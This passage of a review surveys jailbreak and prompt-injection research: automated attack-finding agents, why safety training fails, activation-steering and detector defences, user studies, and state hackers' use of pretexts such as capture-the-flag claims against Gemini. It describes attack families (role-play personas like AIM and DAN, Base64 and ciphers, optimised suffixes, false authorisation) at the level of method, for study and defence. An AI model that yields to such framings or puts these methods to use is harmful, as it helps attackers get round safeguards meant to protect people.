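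A second experiment removed the harmful content. The agent's algorithms had to make a model output ten random tokens, so they couldn't exploit quirks in how models handle dangerous subjects. For a fairer comparison, the researchers tuned 25 existing algorithms, running 100 automated trials on each. On new targets and five models, two of them unused in development, the agent's best algorithms had a lower average loss (1.85) than the best tuned existing algorithm (2.51) or the best untuned one (3.23). But on Llama-2-7B, which the agent had used in development, its two best algorithms did no better than ordinary GCG.

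Panfilov and colleagues then tried these algorithms on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The goal was to make the model output one harmless word instead of following its user's instruction. The best algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best tuned rival succeeded in 82%. The algorithms transferred to this model, but finding each injection string still took a new search using the model's internals, so nobody could run the attack this way on a closed model.

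Most of the improvement came from combining existing methods and tuning the result. In the first run against the filter, two published algorithms each reduced the development loss to about 4.2 on their own. Merging them with a few adjustments reduced it to 1.8, and a new sampling schedule with 26 tuned variants reduced it to 1.2. In the random-token experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently combined the same two published techniques. The few new ideas were mainly ways to free a stuck search, and one of these, iterated local search, already appears in a 2003 handbook of optimisation methods.

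The agents also did far worse without the library. When they started with GCG alone, Opus's best loss in the random-token task rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Both agents still had internet access, and Opus used it to find another published algorithm. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamental algorithmic novelty. They suspect this is partly due to their set-up, because the agent could learn only from complete runs, while a human researcher would also test half-formed ideas. Even so, they found recombining existing methods effective enough to propose such agents as a minimum test for any defence.

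### Agents that explain their attacks

A stored attack doesn't include the reason it worked, so when it fails on a new system, nobody can tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack didn't suit that system. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had research agents store explanations instead. Each "concept" covers why an attack works, what condition it needs and what observation would refute it. For example, a coding agent may accept a claim of ownership without proof. This concept would be refuted if the agent checked who the owner is.

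The research agent must commit to its explanation before it writes the attack, so it can't make one up afterwards to fit a success. A concept enters the final library after at least three confirmations, including one successful attack, and only if

(confirmations + 1) ÷ (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four tests are enough (4/6, or 0.67), but three in five are not (4/7, or 0.57).

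Mao and colleagues collected 117 concepts and tested attacks built from them on Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. Both ran open-weight models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, so the results don't apply to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI supply. With one attempt at each new task, the attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for AutoRISE, the best of five rival methods.

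Two other comparisons make this lead less impressive. Replaying the attack texts published with the test sets, without any search, succeeded about 37% of the time, more than any of the rivals. The research agents also ran on stronger models than most of the rivals did. When Mao and colleagues used the same attacker model for every method, against DeepSeek's model in Claude Code, their method tied with the best rival on one test set (70.0%), led by about one point on another (53.1% to 52.0%), and kept a clear lead only on the third (33.9% to 23.2%).

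The 117 concepts fall into eight families, including false claims of authorisation, harm split across innocent-looking steps, and fiction. These three were already familiar from chatbots. The study adds evidence that explanations help an attack carry over to new tasks. Removing the requirement to state what would refute a concept lowered success on new tasks by 13.4 points on average. In one setting, removing a critic that periodically audits the concepts barely changed success during the search (from 74.0% to 72.5%) but lowered success on new tasks by 17.8 points. A high success rate during a search is therefore weak evidence that the program has found a general attack.

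### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave each of four reasoning models only a set of written instructions and let it talk to a target for ten turns. The study covered nine targets and 70 harmful requests, and its widely quoted success rate is 97.14%.

In that figure, a request counts as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score, which happened for 68 of the 70 requests. Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.86%, largely because it tended to tell the target what it was planning. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker an answer with the highest score on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61.43% and Claude 4 Sonnet on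 2.86%, or two requests. The conversations made a difference, since no target gave an answer with that score more than 4.28% of the time when the same requests were put plainly.

The attacking models mostly flattered the target, claimed an educational purpose or posed hypothetical cases. Hagendorff and colleagues had listed strategies in their instructions to the attackers, and found that the attackers largely kept to them and showed little creativity. Persistence and fluent conversation were enough to defeat many targets from 2024 and 2025.

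### How much skill does an attack still need?

These systems do much of the work that used to need a specialist: reading earlier papers, getting their code to run, combining methods and tuning them. They can also be cheap. Gautam and colleagues spent $116 and about 15 hours on two sets of 200 prompts, using only ordinary paid access to models. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, cites trained attacker models with only one billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models.

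The need for model internals limits the Claudini results but not the others. Agents using the library built by Ma and colleagues, with only ordinary access and ten queries per request, succeeded on 100% of 50 requests against GPT-5.6-Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent's earlier practice on a related OpenAI model may have contributed to the 100% result.

Someone still had to invent the 47 attacks, convert them into working programs and build a reliable judge. Whoever builds the system first does most of that work, and anyone who obtains the finished library benefits from it. None of these studies compared novices with and without such a tool, or gave human experts the same time and budget as the agents, so they don't show how much skill the tools replace.

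None of them tested invention directly, either. To do so, researchers could remove every example of one family, such as ciphers, from an agent's library, cut off the agent's internet access and see whether it still comes up with ciphers. Because the underlying model's training data probably already covers ciphers, the fairest test would use a family that people discovered after that data ended.

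## Do the families reflect real differences in how models fail?

Training a model to resist role-play prompts may also help it resist ciphers if all the families exploit the same few weaknesses. If each family exploits a different weakness, developers will have to fix each one separately. Most classification schemes can't settle which is true because they describe the prompts rather than how models fail.

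### Two causes of failure

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two faults in safety training, and later researchers usually start from their account.

One fault is competing objectives, the conflict between training to be helpful and training to be safe. An instruction to begin with a cheerful agreement, as in the distraction templates, exploits this conflict because it looks harmless and the model tends to follow it.

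The other fault is mismatched generalisation, in which the model can read a form of text that its safety training didn't cover. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests. Against GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked on 7 of them, and "Hello!" in its place worked on 2. Forbidding common refusal phrases worked on 8, and reversing those rules worked on none. The numbers are small, but they support the claim that the wording of the instruction matters.

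Comparing models gives better evidence that there are two causes. AIM, a popular role-play prompt, succeeded on 97% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 75% against GPT-4, the more capable model. Encoding requests in Base64 succeeded on 3% against GPT-3.5, which mostly couldn't read the encoding, but on 34% against GPT-4. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, never complied with AIM, and the most successful role-play prompt worked on only 9% of requests. Yet Base64 succeeded on 38% of requests against Claude, and hiding the request among unrelated tasks succeeded on 47%.

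The families discussed so far can be matched to the two causes, but none of the matches is clean:

| Family | Likely cause | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | competing objectives | an unusual persona may also be unlike anything in safety training |
| Persuasion, such as an educational excuse | competing objectives | safety training may never have covered that excuse |
| Encoding | mismatched generalisation | Base64 worked on 11 requests against GPT-4 when the answer was encoded too, but on only 3 when the answer was in plain text |
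| Distraction | mismatched generalisation | the scripted agreement in the museum audit exploits competing objectives |
| Optimised suffixes | either | the gibberish is unlike the training data, but GCG chooses it to produce an agreeable opening |

The Base64 result is awkward for the theory because Base64 is the theory's clearest example of mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues explain that what the model has already written in its answer influences whether it refuses, and that the agreeable opening exploits this too.

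Combined attacks make the causes even harder to separate. Against Claude v1.3, the agreeable opening alone worked on none of the 32 requests, the ban on refusal phrases on 5, and Base64 on 12. A prompt that used all three worked on 21. The separate successes add up to at most 17, so at least 4 requests succeeded only with the combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses compound attacks to test mismatched generalisation, on the reasoning that a combination takes a prompt further from anything safety training covered. But if the combination also adds pressure to comply, as the one used on Claude v1.3 did, its success can't show which cause was responsible.

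Mismatched generalisation is also hard to refute. Every successful jailbreak is a case that safety training failed to cover, so the term can describe any of them after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for specific failures as poorly understood. Wei and colleagues could test the hypothesis only indirectly because they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude.

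### Do different families have the same effect inside a model?

With open models, researchers can look for the causes directly. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 types of jailbreak on four older chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt, at a middle layer and at the last token of the instruction. For each type of jailbreak that worked well, they then calculated

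v = average of (activations with the jailbreak − activations for the plain request)

The vector v gives the direction and distance that jailbreak moves the model's internal state. Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. The vectors overlap far more than they would by chance, but they still differ considerably. Only 16% to 36% of one vector's squared length (the square of the cosine similarity) lies along the other.

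The researchers then took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model answered. Every vector worked against the other types, which would be unlikely if the types worked in unrelated ways. Average success fell from 100% to 14% or less, depending on the vector and the model, while a random vector of the same length left it at 57% to 71%. The vector from GCG suffixes reduced success to zero on all three models where the researchers tried it. When the researchers instead added the vectors to plain harmful requests, the models complied with 27% to 93% of them, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

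Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component and suggest a common mechanism. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Each vector runs from a request the model refuses to one it usually answers, so every vector should contain the difference between refusing and complying. Subtracting any of them would then push the model back towards refusal, however the original jailbreak worked. The success rates also cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether subtracting a vector undoes the jailbreak or makes the model more likely to refuse in general.

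Other results in the same study suggest that the families do differ. The changes in activation formed separate clusters by jailbreak type, even for GCG, whose suffixes differ from one request to the next. Most jailbreaks also weakened the models' representation of the prompt as harmful, but the size of the drop didn't predict success. Distraction prompts and requests hidden among poetry tasks weakened it most, yet on Vicuna-13B they succeeded 79% and 33% of the time, compared with 97% for AIM.

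The study left out Base64 and another simple cipher, so it provides little evidence about encoding, the family most likely to have its own cause.

### Weaknesses that models have in common

A jailbreak made for one model often works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether this happens because the models represent text in similar ways. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, then ran these on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma series, sampling ten answers to each prompt.

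To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, and then calculated

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either

Harmless prompts prevent the models' refusal behaviour from affecting the measure. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Among less similar models, the results varied widely.

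A correlation like this could arise because similar models also had similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more alike by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from a different series, using the teacher's answers to harmless instructions and the student's own refusals of harmful ones. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after this training, although the student had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request.

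They argue that jailbreaks therefore exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that gaps in safety training can't be the whole explanation. The experiment is good evidence that representations matter for transfer. But the two explanations are compatible, because models that represent text alike may also have the same gaps in safety training.

The finding also doesn't show how many weaknesses the models share, because jailbreaks would transfer well between two similar models whether they shared one flaw or 33 separate ones. The main analysis pools all 33 strategies. Separate results for each strategy would be more informative, especially if imitation made cipher jailbreaks transfer better but didn't change how well role-play jailbreaks transfer.

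### Detectors that miss whole families

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 19 systems that screen prompts for jailbreaks. Some were dedicated detectors, and others were general language models asked to judge whether a prompt was harmful. Its own test set uses 13 techniques to disguise the same 720 requests, 100 of which are harmless.

Detection rates varied widely between techniques. PIGuard and two versions of Prompt Guard, all dedicated detectors, caught 89% to 93% of jailbreaks that users had shared online, but less than 7% of prompts that placed the harmful question among harmless questions and answers. Two other dedicated detectors caught 92% and 52% of these prompts, but they also flagged 41% to 64% of the harmless requests in the same format. The hardest technique to detect was ASCII art, which draws the letters of the request with keyboard characters. The median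 system caught 11.6% of these prompts, and 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half.

Waibl and colleagues conclude that dedicated detectors respond more to an attack's form than to its intent. If so, the families reflect real differences in how detectors fail, because an unfamiliar form can get past them. The benchmark doesn't show whether the families also reflect differences in how the protected models fail, because it tests whether a system flags a prompt, not whether the prompt would work. For example, a model that can't read ASCII art can't answer a request written in it, so no harm results if the detector misses that request.

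### Defences that stop one family and not another

Tests of defences that act inside the model give more direct evidence on this question. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such defences on seven groups of attacks. Several push the model's activations in a fixed direction associated with refusal. The paper's own method, also called TERM, instead measures how widely the model spreads its attention, relative to the starting level for the same prompt, and weakens or reverses one layer's contribution when the spread stays high.

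The table shows the percentage of attacks blocked for four of the seven groups. CAST is one of the fixed-direction defences, and AdaSteer adjusts its strength to each prompt.

| Model and defence | AIM role-play | Cipher | Other languages | Nested scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 57 | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CAST | 100 | 0 | 46 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSteer | 100 | 82 | 100 | 86 |
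| Llama-3.1-8B, TERM | 89 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TERM without its scaling step | 0 | 99 | 3 | 22 |
| Gemma3-4B, no defence | 0 | 91 | 6 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B, no defence | 99 | 92 | 71 | 30 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST blocked every AIM prompt and no ciphers, while the incomplete version of TERM blocked nearly every cipher and no AIM prompts. The two attacks therefore can't depend on exactly the same thing. Undefended models show a similar contrast, since Llama-3.1-8B resisted AIM better than ciphers and Gemma3-4B did the reverse.

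Part of this may be due to models failing to decode the prompt. An attack counts as blocked if the response defeats the harmful objective, so a model that can't read the cipher probably scores as well as one that refuses. The incomplete defence may have damaged the model's ability to read ciphers, and Gemma3-4B may never have had it. GPT-3.5 "resisted" Base64 because it couldn't decode it. Inability is less likely to explain the results for Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, which blocked 99% of AIM prompts and 30% of nested scenarios, since both attacks are a kind of fiction in ordinary language.

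The seven groups also mix families with generation sources. AutoDAN and GCG are search programs, AIM is a single famous template, and "Jailbroken" is a collection, based on work by Wei and colleagues, that includes both role-play and encoding. A high score on AIM may mean only that a model's training covered that template.

Dang and colleagues also plotted the internal states that the attacks produced in Llama-3.1-8B. The groups occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts. The researchers treat these plots as qualitative and say they don't settle whether a common safety direction exists.

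### Holding one family out

A more direct test is to leave one family out. With seven families, a researcher trains a detector or defence on six, tests it on the seventh, and repeats the process until each family has been the one left out. The result to look at is the loss:

loss = detection with the family in training − detection without it

A small loss suggests that the families have something in common, and a large one that the missing family needs its own examples.

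Neither BELLS-O nor TERM is a test of this kind. Waibl and colleagues tested detectors that were already trained, possibly on data that included any of the techniques. Dang and colleagues compared warning signals on data split so that no request appeared in both the training and test sets, but every attack group could appear in both.

Two results come closer to testing whether the families reflect real differences in how models fail. The vectors from Ball and colleagues provide a demanding test, because each came from a single type of jailbreak and still worked on the others. The safety training by Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave partial protection against old DAN prompts, which were probably unlike any of the training attacks.

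A serious weakness of this design is that the held-out family may be nearly the same as one used in training. In BELLS-O, the "few-shot" technique puts the harmful question at the end of a list of harmless questions and answers, and the "distraction" technique puts it earlier in the list. A detector trained on one would probably recognise the other, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it could handle unfamiliar attacks. Holding out both would be fairer, but that requires knowing which families share a mechanism, which the test was supposed to find out. Activation clusters could partly solve this problem. On the Vicuna models, Ball and colleagues found that distraction prompts clustered with poetry prompts, so a researcher could hold out that whole cluster.

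The loss can also look small if one model writes the examples for every family, because a detector may learn to recognise that model's writing. In the first run of the BELLS-O content-moderation test, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, but another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After the researchers had those prompts paraphrased, the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

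A large loss is also ambiguous. The held-out family may exploit a different weakness in the target model, or its text may just differ from the detector's training data.

### A few common causes or many separate weaknesses?

Different families of adversarial prompts may exploit separate weaknesses and still produce the same failure. Most of the evidence for common causes comes from late in the process, when the model is about to refuse or comply, and most of the evidence for separate weaknesses comes from how prompts reach that point.

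*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) found that jailbreaks move a model's activations out of the region that plain harmful requests occupy, beginning in the earliest layers. The activations are widely scattered in those layers and cluster together in deeper ones. Shifting activations in a random direction also weakened the model's defences, often abruptly once the shift was large enough. A jailbreak may therefore not need to shift activations in any particular direction, as long as it moves them far enough from the region the model recognises as harmful.

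If families converge in this way, a defence that acts where they converge should stop most of them. AlphaSteer, another method that steers activations, comes close in the comparison by Dang and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-7B, it blocked at least 95% of the attacks in each of six groups and refused 4.4% of harmless requests worded to look dangerous. On Gemma-2-9B, it blocked at least 98% of the attacks in each group but refused 20.8% of the harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it blocked at least 92% of the attacks in each of five groups, but only 63% of cipher attacks.

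Ciphers are the strongest case for a separate weakness. They depend on an ability that some models lack, they got past several defences that stopped role-play, and the main study of shared directions left them out. Role-play, persuasion and other attacks in ordinary language more plausibly share a final step, although training against one may still leave the rest effective.

Even where the differences are real, the family names don't identify them reliably. AIM and Evil Confidant are both role-play prompts from the same website, but GPT-4 complied with 75% of requests that used AIM and none that used Evil Confidant. Against Qwen1.5-14B, both prompts succeeded about 97% of the time.

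## What do prompts reveal about the attacker?

A prompt's family is a poor guide to who sent it. Operators of AI services still try to infer the kind of sender from the text, because a curious student and a government hacking group call for different responses. The text can contain clues about the sender's skill, budget, access to the model and use of automation. Most of these clues are weak on their own, because attackers copy one another and can use software to write their prompts.

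### Clues in a single prompt

A suffix that looks like gibberish is the strongest clue about the attacker. People rarely write such strings by hand, so someone probably ran a gradient search such as GCG on a model whose internals they could see, but that person may not be the sender. In the challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues held for students in Rome, nobody had the time or resources to run a search. The students could instead paste in triggers that earlier researchers had found, and did so in 51 dialogues. The suffix also doesn't reveal the sender's resources. If the search ran on an open model, the operator of a closed model sees only the finished prompt, not the number of queries it took to make.

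Fluent prose is much weaker evidence of a human author. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) combined 125 harmful requests with 912 strategies from WildJailbreak to make 114,000 prompts, then trained language models on the ones that scored best. The trained models wrote jailbreaks that read more naturally than those from two earlier automated methods, with a perplexity of 24 to 39 compared with 40 to 140.

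| Clue | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable suffix | a gradient search by the sender | the sender copied a published suffix |
| Fluent prose | a human author | a language model wrote it |
| A famous persona, such as DAN | a beginner copying from a forum | an experienced attacker reusing what has worked |
| A long, elaborate scenario | skill and effort | the sender copied it or had a model lengthen it |
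| Thousands of similar prompts | a search for a jailbreak | automated work on some other task |
| A new excuse after a refusal | an attacker who adapts | an honest user explaining the purpose |

Even recognising that a user is attacking can be difficult. Giarrusso and colleagues took 91 successful attacks from the challenge and showed GPT-5 only the user's side of each. It flagged 65.9% as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when the researchers gave it their taxonomy. When asked to name the techniques, it identified on average only 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it.

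### Who shares jailbreaks?

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 as jailbreaks. These came from at least 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one jailbreak. Shen and colleagues conclude that most people who share jailbreaks are amateurs. This is plausible, but one person can have several accounts and an expert may post only once.

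A small group of 28 accounts was far more persistent, producing an average of nine jailbreaks each over more than 100 days. The most active account refined and shared 36 over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Its commitment shows in its posting history, since a single post would have looked much like any other.

The researchers also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similar text, which they called "communities". They linked two prompts if few enough character edits separated them. About 91% of the clusters held fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. A prompt from a large cluster therefore reveals little about its sender, because many people had access to some version of it.

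Length is another doubtful sign of skill. The shared jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts. Their average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT, which suggests that jailbreak writers were adapting to new safeguards. But a change in which templates were popular could also produce these peaks, since the original DAN cluster averaged 426 tokens and a more elaborate cluster averaged 934.

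Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, reached a different conclusion from whole conversations. From 2.2 million, they drew a sample of 103,981 and measured properties such as length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. They compared groups with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(a value from group A is higher) − P(a value from group B is higher)

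Across 36 comparisons, δ averaged 0.016, where 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, which means that a message from one group would be longer than one from the other in about 60% of random pairings. Creo and colleagues infer that human ingenuity limits how complex real jailbreaks become.

Their definition of a jailbreak undermines that inference. They counted a conversation as an attempt if a classifier rated the user's words as toxic, and as a success if it also rated the reply as toxic. An insult could therefore count as a jailbreak attempt, while a polite request in Base64 would probably count as normal conversation. The most cleverly disguised attacks are the most likely to end up in the comparison group, which would hide any extra complexity. The study shows that users who write toxic messages write about as simply as everyone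 else, but it can't show how complex attackers' prompts can get.

### Ninety-two people and one request

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) watched people write jailbreaks from the start. They asked 92 participants to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story and let them try as many times as they liked. Half had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10 ("novices"), and half at 6 or above ("experts"). Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

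The clearest difference was in how people began. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices started by simply asking for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. An analyst could use this as a clue with Bayes' rule:

odds of a novice after the clue = odds before × (share of novices who do it ÷ share of experts who do it)

The ratio here is 39 ÷ 11, or about 3.5. If novices and experts are equally common, someone who opens with the plain request has a 78% chance of being a novice. If only one attacker in five is a novice, the chance is 47%. The better guess is therefore a novice in the first case and an expert in the second, but an operator seldom knows the mix of attackers using the service.

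Surprisingly, originality in a prompt suggested inexperience more than skill. Forty-one experts imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing their keywords and persona names. Novices' prompts were more varied, perhaps because they had seen fewer examples to copy. Some novices presented the request as a way to protect someone from harm, a pretext that wasn't in the researchers' collection of 448 known jailbreaks. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer, but the experts still did better overall.

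Scores didn't differ significantly between participants with and without ChatGPT's help (p = 0.12). People working alone often succeeded, so help wasn't necessary. But with only 46 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and the assistant was a 2023 model that refused direct requests to write a jailbreak. Some participants got around this by asking it only for parts, such as plausible excuses. One relayed messages between the assistant and the target, much as PAIR does automatically.

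Yu and colleagues then automated the revision. Their program used one language model to reword 766 prompts that had failed in the study and another to score the replies. Within 100 rounds, 729 succeeded. The 37 that still failed had started as one- or two-sentence direct requests. Each successful prompt combined a person's idea with a program's wording, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

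These results come from one request to one old model. Participants rated their own expertise, and few rated themselves 8 or higher, so the "experts" may tell us little about professional attackers.

### Why the most popular family wasn't the most successful

In the Italian challenge, 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their nine tasks included getting biased or harmful answers and extracting a secret word. They produced 1,364 dialogues, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled each dialogue with every family it used.

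| Family | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Borrowed automatic triggers | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
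| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" here means corrupting the conversation, not the training data. For example, a student might begin with innocent questions and gradually make them more harmful, or plant a false claim early on.

Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51.0% of the dialogues, but people choose techniques that come to mind and suit the task, usually without knowing how often they succeed. Giving the request an innocent context, a technique in this family, was the only one that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks. People will try such a versatile technique often, sometimes clumsily or on the hardest tasks, and the failures lower its success rate.

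The mix of tasks could explain much of the spread between families. One task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, had a success rate of 48%. Suppose two families are equally effective, succeeding 48% of the time on that task and 10% of the time on the others. If students use the first family on the easy task in 5% of its dialogues and the second in 20%, the overall rates are:

- first family: 0.05 × 48% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.9%
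- second family: 0.20 × 48% + 0.80 × 10% = 17.6%

That gap is nearly as wide as the one between encoding and data poisoning, although neither family in the example is better than the other.

Chance could also easily explain the two-point gap between impersonation and data poisoning, given so few successes. The gap between data poisoning and encoding is about eight points, roughly twice its standard error, which would normally be borderline evidence. It is weaker here because each student contributed many dialogues and these are the two most extreme of the seven families.

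Encoding may also have done poorly because a small model often can't read a cipher, as happened when Wei and colleagues tried Base64 on GPT-3.5. Its success rate also depends on how the researchers treated the source of a prompt. Their taxonomy places short trigger strings, including those found by programs, under encoding, but they counted dialogues that relied mainly on borrowed triggers separately. Including those dialogues would give encoding 25 successes in 190 dialogues, or 13.2%, close to the average for the whole challenge.

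Most dialogues combined techniques, so the family labels in the table add up to 2,296, far more than the number of dialogues. For the same reason, some successes credited to role-play may be due to techniques that students added to it. Scripted openings succeeded 31.1% of the time when students combined them with other techniques, and DAN prompts succeeded 7 times out of 22.

### Jailbreaks in actual misuse

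Google's reports on Gemini are the most detailed published accounts of how hackers try to jailbreak a commercial model. The attacks they describe are much simpler than those in the research literature. According to Computer Weekly, by January 2025 Google had seen only a handful of low-effort attempts. In one, a hacking group pasted public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added its own request for code. Gemini supplied a harmless-looking conversion script but refused to write it in another programming language. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* adds that groups from more than 20 countries had misused the model without finding new techniques.

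By November 2025, some groups were adapting their prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in an already compromised system. When Gemini refused, the hacker claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a legitimate hacking competition, and Gemini helped. The hacker then used the same excuse for other tasks, including phishing. An Iranian group claimed to be working on a university project or writing a paper.

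Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes similar pretexts. One group told Gemini to act as a security expert examining routers. The report also states that in early 2026, attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of leading models.

All these pretexts are forms of impersonation or innocent framing, the most popular family in the Italian challenge. They are much simpler than optimised suffixes, ciphers and trained attacker models, perhaps partly because the hackers didn't need anything more sophisticated. Google points out that the contest questions would have been harmless from a real contestant, so a model that helps security students will also help someone who convincingly pretends to be one. Research attacks, by contrast, usually involve requests that a model should refuse no matter who asks.

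Attackers can also avoid safeguards altogether. PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian group APT28 used against Ukraine, requests computer commands from an open-weight Qwen model without a jailbreak. Others can buy access to an underground service such as Xanthorox, which, according to Google, is advertised as running its own model but relies on jailbroken commercial ones. A customer of such a service may never write or even see a jailbreak, so the skill behind the prompt is the seller's.

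The content of a message sometimes reveals more about the attacker than its technique does. The Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server, which the student pretext alone would not have revealed. Google used this information to disrupt the group's operations.

### What a series of prompts adds

The hacker linked to China claimed in one prompt to be in a contest, and that prompt alone would look like any contestant's question. The sequence was more revealing, because the hacker asked about a compromised system, was refused, and then made much the same request under a new identity. Switching to another family of prompts after a refusal suggests that the sender saw the refusal as an obstacle and changed the prompt to get past it. Someone who copies prompts without understanding them is more likely to send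 the next one on a list, whatever the model replied.

An honest user may also add an explanation after a refusal, so a single change in framing isn't enough to establish bad intent. Contradictory explanations are better evidence. A user who asks the paint question first as an art teacher, then as a chemist and then as a prisoner whose life depends on the answer has probably invented at least two of these identities.

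Splitting a task suggests planning. Someone who wants to hide the paint question could ask for the colour of a plum, then which two paints would match it. Each question is harmless, and only the combination shows what the sender wants. But people also split honest work into steps, so the operator has to judge whether the pieces make sense without the forbidden goal. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the participants who asked ChatGPT only for excuses seem to have understood that it would refuse the whole task.

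Many variations of one prompt suggest automation, but not necessarily a search for a jailbreak. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them, and their repetitiveness showed that the work was automated. Google (2026) also reports frequent attempts by private companies to extract a model's abilities, which typically means sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. A version of PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malware program, is designed to prompt Gemini every hour to rewrite the malware's code. Such regular requests point to a program, but the program sends a fixed prompt and does not adapt it.

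To identify a search, an operator can check whether later prompts depend on earlier replies. They do in PAIR, whereas a fixed list would arrive in the same order whether the model refused or complied. The distraction search by Xiao and colleagues would instead repeat the same 50 requests in one template after another. Once the search is over, the attacker sends only one prompt per new request, so an operator who first sees the attacker then could badly underestimate the effort behind the prompts.

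A user who sends a known jailbreak and then several versions with a few words changed may be testing whether a filter recognises the exact text. But a person polishing a draft or a program rewording prompts at random would produce similar edits. Small edits can also make a jailbreak more effective. After OpenAI's November 2023 update, most of the shared jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested on ChatGPT worked less than 10% of the time. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

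All this depends on the operator being able to link the prompts to one sender. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that one group linked to China used a tool that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and that such tools can hide individual patterns of use. If an attacker sends each part of a task through a different account, or to a different company, no single operator sees the series. Pooling can also make several people's unrelated requests look like one person's plan.

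### Attacks that nobody has collected

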